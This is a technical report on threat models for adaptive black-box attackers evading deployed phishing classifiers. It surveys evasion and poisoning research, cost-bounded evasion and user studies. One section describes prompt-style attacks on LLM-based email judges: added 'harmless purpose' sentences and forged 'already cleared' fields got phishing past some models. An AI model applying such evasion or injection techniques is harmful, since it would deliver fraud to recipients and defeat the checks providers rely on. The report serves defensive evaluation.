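# Threat models for an adaptive black-box attacker against a deployed phishing classifier

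## Phishing classifiers and the parts of a threat model

Phishing is fraud in which an attacker sends a message or puts up a web page that appears to come from a bank, an employer or a delivery firm, and uses it to collect passwords or money or to get into an organization's network. A phishing classifier is a model that scores a message or page for phishing and blocks it when the score reaches a threshold. Attackers often respond to a block by changing the message and trying again, usually without access to the model's internals. An attacker who does this is called an adaptive black-box attacker.

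How well a phishing classifier resists attack depends on the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. A threat model states the assumptions about each, and a claim that the system is secure holds only under those assumptions.

### How a deployed system handles an email

In a large mail service, the deployed system includes many components besides the classifier. According to Microsoft's *Built-in security features for all cloud mailboxes*, the company's cloud service first checks the sender's reputation and rejects most spam at that point, before any model scores the text. It then scans for malware, applies any rules the customer's administrators have written, and runs the content filter, which labels mail as bulk, spam or phishing. Messages the filter marks as high-confidence phishing always go to quarantine, where by default only administrators can see them.

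According to Microsoft's documentation, Defender for Office 365 also checks who sent the message. It uses SPF (a domain's published list of the servers that may send its mail), DKIM (a cryptographic signature on the message) and DMARC (the domain owner's published policy for mail that fails those checks). Machine learning models then analyze the header, body and links, and the service opens suspicious links in an isolated environment called a sandbox. After delivery, the service checks links again when someone clicks them and can remove phishing messages from mailboxes. Users can report phishing that the service missed and legitimate mail that it wrongly flagged.

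A simpler pipeline is enough for most purposes. Sender checks run first. A text classifier then computes a score s(x) for the message x, and a higher score means the message looks more like phishing. The system blocks the message if s(x) ≥ τ, where τ is the threshold, and delivers it otherwise. Users report some of the phishing it delivered and some of the legitimate mail it blocked, and the provider periodically retrains the classifier with these reports added to the training data.

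Testing the classifier alone is not enough to measure the security of the deployed system. A reworded message can score below τ and still be rejected because of the server it came from, and a message that reaches the inbox can be removed an hour later.

### The threshold and the two error rates

Two numbers describe a classifier at a given threshold:

- true positive rate: TPR(τ) = P(s(x) ≥ τ | x is phishing), also known as recall or the detection rate
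- false positive rate: FPR(τ) = P(s(x) ≥ τ | x is legitimate)

Lowering τ raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate. A provider could catch every phishing message by setting τ low enough to block all mail, so it has to choose the threshold by how much legitimate mail it is willing to block. *CyberCane* (Hakim, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure: the organization sets a maximum false positive rate, say 1%, and places τ above the scores of 99% of a sample of legitimate mail. That threshold then determines the detection rate. Engineers call the chosen threshold the operating point and usually state it by its false positive rate.

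The running example from here on is a hypothetical mail provider whose text classifier catches 95% of unmodified phishing at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Whether that false positive rate is low enough depends on how rare phishing is. *PhreshPhish* (Dalton, Pargi and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this in its benchmarks for phishing web pages, where the share of phishing runs from 0.05% to 5%. If 5% of a million messages are phishing, the provider's classifier catches 47,500 of them and blocks 950 legitimate messages, which is a tolerable ratio. If 0.05% are phishing, it catches 475 and blocks about 1,000 legitimate ones, so roughly two out of three blocked messages are mistakes. With that same 0.05% share, a false positive rate of 1% would produce about 21 mistakes for every phishing message caught, and users would soon stop trusting the filter.

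Commercial promises are stricter still. Microsoft commits to a false positive ratio below 1 in 250,000 and spam effectiveness above 99%, while the running example's 0.1% is 1 in 1,000. The comparison is loose because Microsoft's figures cover a whole service and the 0.1% belongs to a single classifier, but it suggests how little room a provider has to lower τ when attacks get through.

A classifier's operating point can also shift when the mail changes, even if the threshold stays the same. Hakim and colleagues set thresholds for a 1% false positive rate on older public mail, then ran the same classifiers on a newer collection and found rates of 20.2% to 22.9%. For a hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day, that means about 2,000 false alarms instead of the expected 100. The classifiers still ranked phishing above legitimate mail well enough, but the legitimate mail had changed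 and the old threshold no longer suited it. The provider then has to raise τ, which leaves an attacker with less to change. A figure for resistance to evasion therefore applies only to one operating point on one body of mail, and it is hard to use unless the report states both.

### Evasion and poisoning

An evasion attack changes a malicious input so that a trained model classifies it as harmless. It leaves the model unchanged, whereas a poisoning attack changes the model by tampering with its training data. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues made this distinction early, in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006). They used "causative" for poisoning and "exploratory" for evasion and other probing of a finished model.

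Poisoning enters the pipeline at its last step, retraining on recent mail. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied an organization that periodically retrains the open-source filter SpamBayes, for instance every week, on everyone's received mail. Their attacker could write message bodies but not headers. The organization correctly labeled every attack message as spam, but the messages contained many ordinary words, so the filter learned to associate those words with spam. With 101 such messages in a training set of about 10,000, the filter misfiled so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it on.

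Poisoning and evasion need different defenses and different tests. A provider defends against poisoning by controlling what enters the training set, but a clean training set does not prevent evasion. The attacker in the running example only attempts evasion and does not try to influence retraining. Retraining still matters to this attacker, because an evasion that works on Monday may fail after the next update.

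### Goal, knowledge, capability, strategy

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the study of evasion to 2004, when two groups of researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a linear classifier and leave it readable. Ten years later, the discovery of similar weaknesses in image recognition made the subject famous, and many newer papers give that as its starting point.

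Early work had no common way to specify which attacker a result was about. Barreno's group supplied the first version in 2006, classifying attacks by whether they influence training, whether they target one particular input or any of a broad class, and what kind of harm they do. The longer treatment, *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), defined a threat model as "a profile of attackers, describing motivation and capabilities" and tied the harms to the two error rates. An attacker violates integrity by causing false negatives, which let hostile input in, and availability by causing false positives, which keep legitimate traffic out, as when an unscrupulous merchant gets a filter to block a competitor's sales traffic. The paper did not yet treat the attacker's knowledge as a separate category, but included it under capabilities.

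*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in a journal in 2014) set out the four parts of a threat model that most later work uses.

The goal is what the attacker tries to maximize, such as the share of malicious messages that the classifier lets through. In phishing, it is normally an integrity violation. It can be narrow (getting a specific message to a specific finance director) or broad (getting any variant of a campaign to anyone), and the narrow goal is harder to reach.

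A threat model specifies what the attacker knows about the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters and any feedback the classifier gives. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model. A grey-box attacker knows part of it, for example the features but not the parameters. A black-box attacker knows nothing about its internals and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs.

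The labels are less precise than they look. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker knows what the classifier is for, and so has a fair idea of what data it was trained on and which changes to an input might affect its output. Papers also define the labels differently. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, call an attack grey-box if the attacker sees the classifier's confidence scores, while the current American government taxonomy, described below, counts that as black-box. When a paper says only "black-box", readers need to check what feedback the attacker got.

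Capability is what the attacker can change, and within what limits. A phisher has full control over the wording and partial control over the sending infrastructure, but the message must still contain its link or request and convince the recipient. Rosenberg and colleagues see this need to preserve the malicious function as perhaps the main difference between attacks on security classifiers and attacks on image recognition, where any change to a pixel still leaves a valid picture.

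Strategy follows from the other three. Biggio and colleagues assume that the attacker acts rationally, so that once an analyst has fixed the goal, the knowledge and the capability, the best attack is the solution to an optimization problem. For evasion, write Φ(x) for the set of permitted revisions of a message x. The attacker looks for

x* = argmin over x′ ∈ Φ(x) of s(x′),

the permitted revision with the lowest score, and succeeds against the classifier if s(x*) < τ. A white-box attacker can search for x* directly. A black-box attacker cannot compute s and has to approximate the search, by building a substitute model or by sending test messages, and each test message may carry a cost.

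The current reference is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2 E2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In it, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out to unify the earlier schemes. They classify attacks on predictive models by the stage of learning at which they happen, then by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge. Poisoning happens during training and evasion during deployment. They include privacy compromise, such as extracting training data or the model itself, as a goal alongside compromising integrity and availability. They divide capability into six items: control of the training data, control of the model, control of the test data, control of the source code, limits on control over labels, and query access. An adaptive black-box phisher needs control of the test data (the phisher's own messages) and query access (some way to learn what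 became of them). The taxonomy has no separate heading for strategy, but it lists named classes of attack and links each to the capabilities it requires.

### Why a robustness claim needs a threat model

Suppose the mail provider announces that its classifier is robust to evasion but states no limits on the attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that such claims are often either impossible to falsify or trivially false. If a researcher gets a phishing message past the filter, the provider can always reply that its claim did not cover an attacker who sent so many test messages or changed the text so much, so no experiment can disprove the claim. If the claim instead covers every attacker, it is false before anyone runs a test, because an attacker without limits could alter the model's weights or replace the phishing message with a harmless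 one, which the filter would correctly deliver.

The provider can fix this by specifying the attacker. For example, it might claim that no more than one in ten blocked messages will get through when the attacker can reword the body but must keep the link and the request, sees only whether each message arrived, and sends at most 100 test messages. A single well-run attack within those limits could refute the claim. Carlini and colleagues hold that anyone trying to break a defense should do so under its stated conditions. An attack outside those conditions may be useful research, and may show that the defense has little practical worth, but it does not refute the claim.

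### What "95% detection" leaves open

The provider's 95% is an average over phishing messages as they arrived. In the notation above it is P(s(x) ≥ τ). For an attacker who can revise, the relevant quantity is

P( min over x′ ∈ Φ(x) of s(x′) ≥ τ ),

the share of messages for which every permitted revision still scores high enough to block. Since leaving a message alone is one of the options, this share cannot exceed 95%. Nothing in the test keeps it above zero.

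Two classifiers could each block 950 of the same 1,000 phishing messages, one mostly because of stock phrases and the other because of the combination of a request for credentials and an unfamiliar link. An attacker can remove the phrases and still commit the fraud, but cannot remove the request. After one round of rewording, the first classifier may block very little and the second nearly as much as before. Their test results were the same because nobody had rewritten any of the test messages after seeing them blocked. Biggio and colleagues trace the problem to an assumption in ordinary evaluation that future data will follow the same distribution as the data already collected. An adversary who reacts to the classifier deliberately violates that assumption. Spammers did so in 2005, when they began putting their text inside images, where filters that analyzed text could not read it.

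A 95% detection rate does not determine how many revisions an attacker needs to get a blocked message through. The 5% miss rate is a frequency across different messages, not the chance that a new version of one blocked message will pass. If each revision had an independent 5% chance of passing, an attacker would have better than even odds after 14 tries, since 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.49. But versions of one message resemble each other, so all of them may fail, and an attacker who learns from each result may need far fewer than 14.

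Published results suggest that a phishing classifier's clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on unaltered inputs, is a poor predictor of its accuracy under attack. In *An Evasion Attack against ML-based Phishing URL Detectors*, Sabir, Babar and Gaire (2020) rebuilt 41 URL classifiers of a kind with high published accuracy. Their attack evaded them with average success rates of 66% for URLs imitating famous brands and 85% for those imitating lesser-known ones. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports results for one attack in five test configurations of 498 inputs each. In one configuration, the attack flipped 374 of the 443 inputs the detector had classified correctly, and accuracy fell from 88.96% to 13.86%. The ranking also changed. The three configurations that started above 84% all ended below 14%, while the two that started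 at 47% and 63% ended at about 27%. Five configurations are a small sample, but choosing among them by clean accuracy would have selected one of the three that did worst under attack.

Revision does not always work, though. Hakim and colleagues found that rewriting phishing emails with large language models did not lower the recall of trained detectors, or of detectors that compare messages by embeddings, which are numerical representations of their meaning. The rewrites came from an existing dataset, and nobody had selected them for low scores on these detectors, so the study did not measure how the detectors would perform against an attacker who did.

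## What counts as a successful evasion

A tester can search for the lowest-scoring permitted revision of a message only after deciding which revisions to permit. Written out in full, the evasion problem for a phishing message x is to

find x′ ∈ Φ(x) such that s(x′) < τ and V(x′) = 1,

where Φ(x) is the set of permitted revisions, as before, and V(x′) is 1 if the result still works as phishing and 0 if it does not. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022), in *SpacePhish*, impose the same conditions on web pages: after the change, the page must still be malicious and its phishing logic must still function. Replacing a look-alike web address with the real company's address does not count, because the result is no longer a phishing page.

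Every term here needs a definition before anyone can count successes. Φ(x) depends on what kind of change the tester allows, and V(x′) depends on who must be deceived and what they must be deceived into doing. The condition s(x′) < τ doesn't specify how long the message stays delivered or how many others like it get through. Two testers who make these choices differently can report very different success rates against the same classifier.

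### Small edits and free rewriting

One common limit on changes is a similarity bound,

Φ_ε(x) = {x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ ε},

where d might count the changed words or measure the distance between the embeddings of the two messages. Such a bound makes results easy to compare.

A limit on how far a message may differ from the original suits phishing badly. Changing one character in the link can make a message worthless to the attacker, while a message that shares no sentence with the original can work just as well. Defenses with a mathematical guarantee usually assume such a limit, but Apruzzese and colleagues, citing Carlini's group, object that real attackers have no reason to respect it.

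The alternative is to limit the change by function, so that the attacker may write anything that keeps the link and the request. The mail provider's sample claim above uses this limit, and a complete rewrite by a language model is an ordinary evasion under it. A tight similarity bound would put the same rewrite outside Φ(x), so it would count as a new phishing message and would not show how robust the classifier is on x.

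Free rewriting also changes what the success rate measures. If any wording is allowed, Φ(x) is the same set for every message with the same link and request, and so is its lowest score. The original wording then matters only as a starting point for the search. If the provider has blocked 1,000 differently worded messages from one campaign, all with the same link and request, a single wording that scores below τ counts as an evasion of all 1,000. The best possible attack therefore succeeds on either all of them or none. A tester who allows free rewriting should count distinct requests as well as messages.

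A large Φ(x) makes it more likely that some wording passes, but the attacker still has to find that wording, which may be hard. Hakim and colleagues did not search for such wording, and their rewrites did not lower recall.

### Changes to the page and changes to its features

Many classifiers first extract features from a message or page, such as the length of the web address or the share of links that lead to other sites, and then score those features with a model. The score of a message or page x is s(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ extracts the features and g is the model. A researcher can attack in the input space, by editing x, or in the feature space, by editing the numbers in φ(x). Editing the numbers is convenient because some public datasets contain nothing else.

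The edited feature values may not describe any page that someone could build. As Apruzzese and colleagues summarize the argument, Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse mapping problem and consider feature-space evaluations unreliable because of it.

Apruzzese and colleagues refine the distinction by asking where in the detector's workflow a change enters. Take a page whose address has 40 characters, and an attacker who wants the detector to treat it as having 20:

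- In the website space, the attacker edits the page itself, and so has to use an address that really has 20 characters.
- In the preprocessing space, the attacker interferes with feature extraction, so that the detector records 20 although the address still has 40. The value must still pass the detector's consistency checks.
- In the machine-learning space, the attacker overwrites the features after those checks, and could even set the length to 0, which no real address has.

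Any phisher can work in the website space, but the other two spaces require write access to the detector. Apruzzese and colleagues defend older feature-space studies on this basis: an attacker with write access does not face the inverse mapping problem, and someone who has taken over a device that runs its own detector may have such access. The defense is valid, but it assumes a much more powerful attacker. The phisher in the running example cannot write to the provider's servers, and an attacker who could would probably use that access for something more valuable than falsifying the length of an address.

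To measure how much the difference matters, the researchers built 18 detectors from two datasets, three learning algorithms and three sets of features (address only, page content only, and both). They ran 12 attacks on each detector, combining four levels of access with three targets (the address features, the content features, or both). At the lowest level, the attacker edits the page, knows some of the features but nothing about the model, and never learns whether an edit worked. At the next level, the attacker still edits only the page but knows part of how the detector computes its features. The two highest levels add write access to the preprocessing space and to the machine-learning space. The researchers repeated everything 50 times on fresh random samples to test whether small differences were statistically significant.

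The easiest attack on both kinds of feature significantly reduced detection in five of the six detectors that used both. On one dataset, a logistic regression model fell from catching 86% of the pages to 36%, while a random forest and a neural network fell from nearly 95% to about 80%. On the other dataset, the random forest showed no significant loss (p = 0.22). A random forest that used only the address improved from catching 56% of pages to about 84%, because the attacker's guesses made the pages look more suspicious.

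Writing directly into the features did more damage. On one dataset, detectors that used only page content missed every sample altered this way, in the machine-learning space, but did much better when the attacker targeted the same features through the page or the preprocessing. A feature-space result can therefore overstate what an ordinary phisher could do, though it does not always. For some detectors, changes made in preprocessing had about the same effect as changes to the page. *Multi-SpacePhish* (Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti, 2024), an extension of the work, reports that combining changes to the page with changes to the features cut one detection rate from 0.95 to 0. The combined attack also requires write access to the features.

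The weakest attack is the most relevant to the running example, though its effect was usually modest. It needs no queries and only a few lines of code. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that phishers put up thousands of sites a day, so losing even one percentage point can matter.

### The price of a change

A limit on changes can also take the form of a budget:

Φ_B(x) = {x′ : C(x → x′) ≤ B},

where C is the total cost of the changes. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, calculated how large B has to be. They used a public dataset of 11,055 websites described by 30 features, each with the value −1 (typical of phishing), 0 (neutral) or +1 (typical of legitimate sites). Their attacker can only raise values, which corresponds to removing signs of phishing.

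The effort score for a change depends on how long the change takes. A phisher can make a one-unit change within a day, such as changing where the links on a page lead. A four-unit change takes several weeks of outside effort, such as building up traffic. Moving a feature from −1 to +1 takes 2 units for surface features of the page, 6 for intermediate ones such as the length of the domain registration, and 8 for infrastructure such as the age of the domain. For each phishing site that a model caught, an exhaustive search found the set of changes with the lowest total effort that made the model classify the site as legitimate.

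The median cost of evasion was 2 units for all four models tested, although their accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 96.5%. With a budget of 4, almost every site could evade detection. Under the standard costs, three features accounted for more than 80% of all edits in the lowest-cost evasions. In one model, these were where the page's links lead, the state of its security certificate and where its forms send data.

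Allagan and colleagues conclude from this that no choice of model can raise robustness above the cost of the lowest-cost change unless the features or the costs also change. Their proof shows only that if some share of the sites a model catches can evade it through one change of minimal cost, then at least that share has an evasion cost no higher than that minimum, which comes close to restating the premise. It does not show that every model must have such sites, and a model that blocks everything has none. The evidence for the broader claim is that four quite different models had the same median, which is suggestive but comes from one dataset.

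Taking away the easy changes did help, but it reduced accuracy. The researchers trained models on only eight features, most of them hard to fake, and assumed that a phisher cannot make infrastructure look fully legitimate in time. With three of the four models, 17–19% of the sites then had no evasion within the largest budget tested. The other sites remained as easy to disguise as before, because the certificate was among the eight features and a phisher can get one for free within a day. Accuracy in those three models fell from 95.0–96.5% to about 90%.

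The dataset dates from 2015, and the costs assigned to feature changes are the researchers' estimates. Doubling the cost of surface changes doubled the median cost but left the same three features at the top, so the ranking is more robust than the median of 2. More seriously, Allagan and colleagues did not test V(x′). They changed the feature values without building the corresponding pages, so some of the lowest-cost evasions may describe pages that no longer collect a password.

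### Whether anyone is still deceived

An attacker could get a blocked message past the filter by removing everything suspicious from it, leaving only a statement that some unnamed matter needs attention. The message would fool nobody, but it would still count as a successful evasion if the success rate were based on delivered messages.

The attacker cares about a product of two probabilities:

P(success) = P(delivered) × P(recipient acts | delivered).

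Suppose the attacker sends 1,000 copies of a message and the provider's classifier blocks 950. If one in ten of the 50 remaining recipients acts on the message, the attacker has 5 victims. A vaguer version reaches 500 recipients, ten times as many, but only one in 200 acts on it, so the attacker is worse off, with 2.5 victims on average.

Requiring every message to contain a link or a request would exclude the vague message, but also some real attacks. A fraudster may open with an innocuous note and make the request two replies later. The tester has to judge that kind of fraud by the whole exchange, since the opening message alone never satisfies V.

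User studies give some idea of the second probability. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* that a phishing page must get past a detector to succeed, but that this is not enough. They told 470 people in the United States that the study was about phishing and showed each of them screenshots of 15 pages. Half the participants saw legitimate pages mixed with ordinary phishing pages. The other half saw legitimate pages mixed with evasive phishing pages, some of which the researchers had altered to get past their own detector and some of which had got past a commercial detector in real use.

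| Type of phishing page | Share of answers that recognized it |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51% |
| Evasive, all types together | 62% |
| Altered by adding typos | 85% |
| Altered in three other ways | 50–56% |
| Evasive pages from real attacks | 63% |

Three of the four laboratory alterations did not measurably reduce a page's credibility. The fourth, typos, cut the share of answers that took the page for legitimate from 49% to 15%. A change that makes a page less convincing can still be a good evasion when the detector blocks almost all unaltered pages. If the provider's 5% miss rate applied to pages like those in the laboratory, 50 of 1,000 unaltered pages would get through and about 25 would deceive someone. With typos, the attacker would do better once more than roughly 160 of the 1,000 got through.

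Yuan and colleagues told their participants what to look for, so people going about their day would probably recognize fewer pages. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) presented its survey as one about website content and did not mention phishing. The 126 participants saw 20 screenshots, 18 of them real phishing pages that had got past one component of a security company's detector. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each screenshot showed a page of a popular brand. The phishing pages averaged about 4, and the first five averaged about 4.5. People who worked with computers or took an interest in them did no better than others on the early pages. A crude imitation near the end averaged about 3.

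The contrast between good and poor imitations is plausible, but the order of the pages exaggerates it. Every participant saw the most convincing pages first and the crudest last, so that an obvious fake would not alert them early, and accumulated suspicion may explain some of the later doubt. Agreeing that a screenshot shows a brand's page is also a smaller step than typing in a password. Neither study measured what people would have done, so both are better evidence for comparing kinds of page than for estimating P(recipient acts | delivered).

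The formula also assumes that the classifier and the victim receive the same x′, which is not always true of web pages. A visual detector compares a screenshot with the pages of known brands, but the page may look different by the time the visitor sees it. Yuan, Rado and colleagues, in *I can’t recognize (yet)*, tested whether people distrust pages that exploit this gap. The 247 participants, who had been warned about phishing and about tampering with how pages load, said they would fully or somewhat trust 72% of the altered pages. That part of the study included no unaltered pages for comparison. For such attacks, the tester has to compute s from what the detector captured and judge V by what the person saw.

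### One message or a whole campaign

Under the definition so far, a message that reaches an inbox counts as a success even if its link is on a blocklist an hour later. An hour may be enough for an attacker who wants to catch one particular finance director, but a campaign aimed at 10,000 people will lose everyone who has not yet opened the message. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that most phishers will not invest much in an evasion because it is worthless once the page is on a blocklist. A definition of success therefore needs a time limit, for example that the message is still in the inbox, with a working link, 24 hours after delivery.

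A campaign also needs varied samples. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, note that an attacker who has found one passing sample can keep sending it only until the defender blocks it. They therefore judge an attack by its accuracy, which is the share of attack samples that the classifier accepts, and its diversity, which they measure by how far apart the accepted samples lie in feature space.

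One study compared two strategies on ten datasets, three of them from security tasks (spam, network intrusion and telling humans from bots). Each attacker could submit 1,000 test samples, learned only whether the classifier accepted them, and then produced 2,000 attack samples. One attacker stayed close to samples that had already passed. The other used the 1,000 results to train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target, and looked for passing samples over a much wider area. Measured by the share of attack samples accepted, the cautious attacker did better against a simple linear classifier, averaging 97.7% compared with 91.2% for the wide-ranging one.

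Then the researchers simulated a blocklist. The defender stored the 2,000 attack samples and rejected anything that closely resembled one of them, while each attacker produced 2,000 more without knowing about the list. The list stopped 45% of the cautious attacker's new samples on average, but on eight of the ten datasets it stopped none of the wide-ranging attacker's. A stricter list would also have rejected more legitimate samples.

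The ranking of two attacks can reverse when the goal changes from one message to a campaign. The size of the effect in real email is uncertain, because Sethi and Kantardzic worked with feature vectors and did not check that an email with those features could exist or would still defraud anyone. A real blocklist also works differently, since it may list the link or the sending server, and then 2,000 differently worded messages with the same link could all be blocked together. For a campaign, the provider should measure how many messages remain delivered after its blocklists have had time to react, and it should let the attacker vary whatever those blocklists match on.

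### Text that works as an instruction

When the classifier is a language model, Φ(x) includes changes that alter the task the model performs or give it a false premise, in addition to those that change the evidence. Such changes hardly exist for conventional text classifiers, which treat every word as evidence. If a sender adds a sentence declaring the email harmless, a conventional classifier's score moves by whatever weight those words acquired in training. A language model receives the provider's policy and the sender's email as text, often in a single sequence. Its developers trained it to follow instructions and take account of context, and nothing in the sequence reliably separates the provider's instructions from the sender's words.

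*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several such systems on the same 100 phishing emails in October 2026. They included two of OpenAI's GPT models, three open-weight GLM models, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3, and TypeSafe AI's Jev, which answers preset questions with probabilities and generates no text. Before any attack, the GLM models caught 77–81% of the emails, the GPT models and Jev 61–64%, and Llama Guard 3 52%.

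The researchers then added one sentence that gave each email a harmless purpose. Llama Guard 3 missed 62% of the emails it had caught before, so its total fell from 52 of the 100 to about 20. The same attack got at most 28% of the caught emails past any of the GPT and GLM models, and none past Jev. Random variation in Llama Guard 3's answers cannot explain its result, because it gave the same verdict every time the researchers resubmitted an unchanged email. But the 62% is based on only 52 emails, so it has a sampling error of about 13 points either way.

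Safety classifiers don't always fail in this way. Prompt Guard 2, another Meta classifier, detects instructions hidden in text, and a similar sentence raised the share it flagged from 66% to 100%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to training, since a model that has learned to detect hidden instructions treats a remark about the input as a warning sign.

The 62% success rate measures whether s(x′) < τ, but not V(x′). Li and colleagues state that it records whether a message passes, not the harm that follows, and they did not show the altered emails to people. Recipients who can read the added sentence may well find it odd, as participants in the 2024 user study did with typos. To claim a full evasion, a tester has to show that the email still persuades with the added sentence, or that the recipient would not see that sentence.

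In these tests, false statements about the content were a greater danger than direct commands. Forged data fields reporting that an earlier check had cleared the email got up to 29% of the caught emails past Jev and 33% past the GPT-6 Astra model, compared with 8–11% for the GLM models. Fields that only claimed some authority, such as an administrator's approval, got no more than 5% past Jev. Telling the model to ignore its question worked on none of the systems, though this was tested on a separate task, screening harmful requests.

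Whether an attacker could forge such fields depends on how the provider passes emails to the model. If the provider sends the whole email as one block of text, the attacker can only write something that resembles a field. If the provider's software copies parts of the email into a structured record, the attacker may be able to create a real field. In both cases the attacker writes only the email, so a tester has to run the attack through the provider's software to find out what the model receives.

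## What the attacker knows

An attacker can forge a field in the provider's records only if they know the field exists. A black-box attacker may or may not know this, because "black-box" refers only to knowledge of the model's internals, and the field belongs to the software around the model.

A useful description of the attacker's knowledge records, for each part of the system, whether the attacker knows it, can estimate it or has no idea of it. Biggio and Roli write this knowledge as θ = (D, X, f, w), where D is the training data, X the features, f the learning algorithm and w the trained parameters. A hat marks an item that the attacker can only estimate. One kind of grey-box attacker knows the features and the learning algorithm but has to collect similar data and fit new parameters, which gives θ = (D̂, X, f, ŵ). A black-box attacker has to estimate all four items, which gives θ = (D̂,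 X̂, f̂, ŵ).

A phishing threat model also needs to list the threshold τ and the surrounding defenses, such as sender checks and blocklists. Biggio and colleagues count τ among the parameters in their spam-filtering example, but it should be listed separately because a provider can change it without retraining. An attacker who can compute the score and knows τ can stop revising a message as soon as its score falls below τ. One who has to guess τ needs a safety margin, and every extra change may make the message less convincing.

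For the phisher in the running example, the list might read as follows.

| Item | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Estimated | Public email collections resemble it, but the provider's own mail and user reports are private |
| Features | Estimated | The classifier reads the text, but the phisher does not know how it represents the text |
| Type of model | Estimated | A few types are common |
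| Parameters | Unknown | The model runs only on the provider's servers |
| Threshold | Unknown | The provider keeps it private and can move it |
| Surrounding defenses | Partly known | Sender checks follow public standards, but reputation scores and customers' own rules are private |

"Estimated" covers a wide range of knowledge, so a threat model should state what the estimate is based on. For training data, an attacker can draw on a lot of public email. In *Every Character Counts*, Chiper and Ionescu (2025) gathered 227,973 emails, 108,032 of them phishing, from 11 public collections. Anyone can download the same collections, but several date from 2005 to 2008 and are a poor guide to what a provider's mail looks like now.

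*Mitigating Adversarial Gray-Box Attacks Against Phishing Detectors* (Apruzzese and Subrahmanian, 2022) classifies attackers by the percentage of the detector's features they know, from 0% for black-box to 100% for white-box. By that measure, an attacker who knows every feature but none of the weights is white-box. *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2020) calls an attacker who knows the classification rules but not their weights grey-box.

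### Two papers that say "black-box"

In *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026) trained two classifiers on 82,255 emails: a logistic regression model that uses word frequencies, and DistilBERT, a small language model. Their black-box attacker can reword an email but has no access to the weights, the training data or the confidence scores. They describe this as a realistic approximation of how phishers keep revising emails to get past deployed filters.

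The test, however, used 275 emails from a set that Gholampour and Verma had published in 2023, before either classifier existed. The attacker therefore never learned how these classifiers responded to an email, and never revised one based on a response.

Chiper and Ionescu also study phishing emails, call their attacker black-box and withhold the model's weights. But their attacker can submit an email to the model and see the predicted class, so it could try one change, find that the email is still blocked and try another. The attacker in the other paper cannot learn from failed attempts.

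In Ahmed and Pourmoafi's test, accuracy fell from about 99% to 64% for both classifiers, mostly because they flagged legitimate emails as phishing. Of the 163 phishing emails, the logistic regression model missed 21 (13%) and DistilBERT missed 15 (9%), compared with just over 1% on ordinary test mail. These miss rates apply to an attacker who prepares emails in advance and sends them blind. An attacker with Chiper and Ionescu's access might do much better against the same two classifiers.

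Other fields use the term "black-box" even more loosely. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026), the black-box attacker has labeled training data and knows which features the system extracts, but cannot query the target.

### Kerckhoffs' principle

Carlini and colleagues hold that a threat model should assume the attacker knows how the defense works, even if the attacker is otherwise black-box. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs' principle, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who stated it for military ciphers in 1883. The argument for it has three premises:

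1. The design will probably get out. Employees change jobs, companies publish papers and documentation, and attackers take software apart.
2. The defender may not notice when it gets out, and cannot quickly replace it.
3. A security claim that depends on the attacker's ignorance of the design fails once the attacker learns the design.

If all three hold, the defender should make only claims that would still be true if the design were published, and should keep secret only something small and replaceable, like a cipher's key.

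An attacker can probably learn the broad design of a phishing filter, because providers advertise that they use machine learning and document the order of their checks. The attacker is less likely to learn details that never leave the provider's servers, such as the exact list of features. Knowledge of the design also probably stays useful longer than knowledge of a particular model, since a provider can retrain a model overnight but cannot redesign its whole pipeline that fast.

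The third premise fits classifiers less well than ciphers. Someone who knows how a good cipher works still cannot read the message without the key, so keeping the design secret adds almost no security. A classifier usually has no key. Evasion tends to get gradually easier as the attacker learns more about the classifier, and a provider that loses one secret may still benefit from keeping the others.

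The principle tells the defender only to treat the design as public, which is a weaker assumption than giving the attacker the trained weights. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box tests, in which the attacker also has the weights, because a defense that withstands a white-box attacker will also withstand a black-box one, but not necessarily the reverse. This reasoning is sound if the white-box search is thorough. But Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, point out that over a decade of research has produced no complete solution to evasion. A provider should therefore expect the attacker to win a white-box test, and the result will not show how much protection the provider's secrets were giving. To measure that protection, the provider has to repeat the test while withholding individual items from the attacker.

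### What a provider can count on keeping secret

Kerckhoffs' principle allows some secrets. Carlini and colleagues write that a defense should generally rely on a secret only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract any information about it by querying the system.

The threshold only half meets the first condition. The provider can change τ quickly but can't move it far without making one of the two error rates too high, so an attacker who learned the old value would have a good idea of the new one. The threshold fails the second condition because an attacker can tell which side of τ a message fell on by whether it was delivered or blocked. The attacker may never need the value of τ, since a message that gets delivered is enough.

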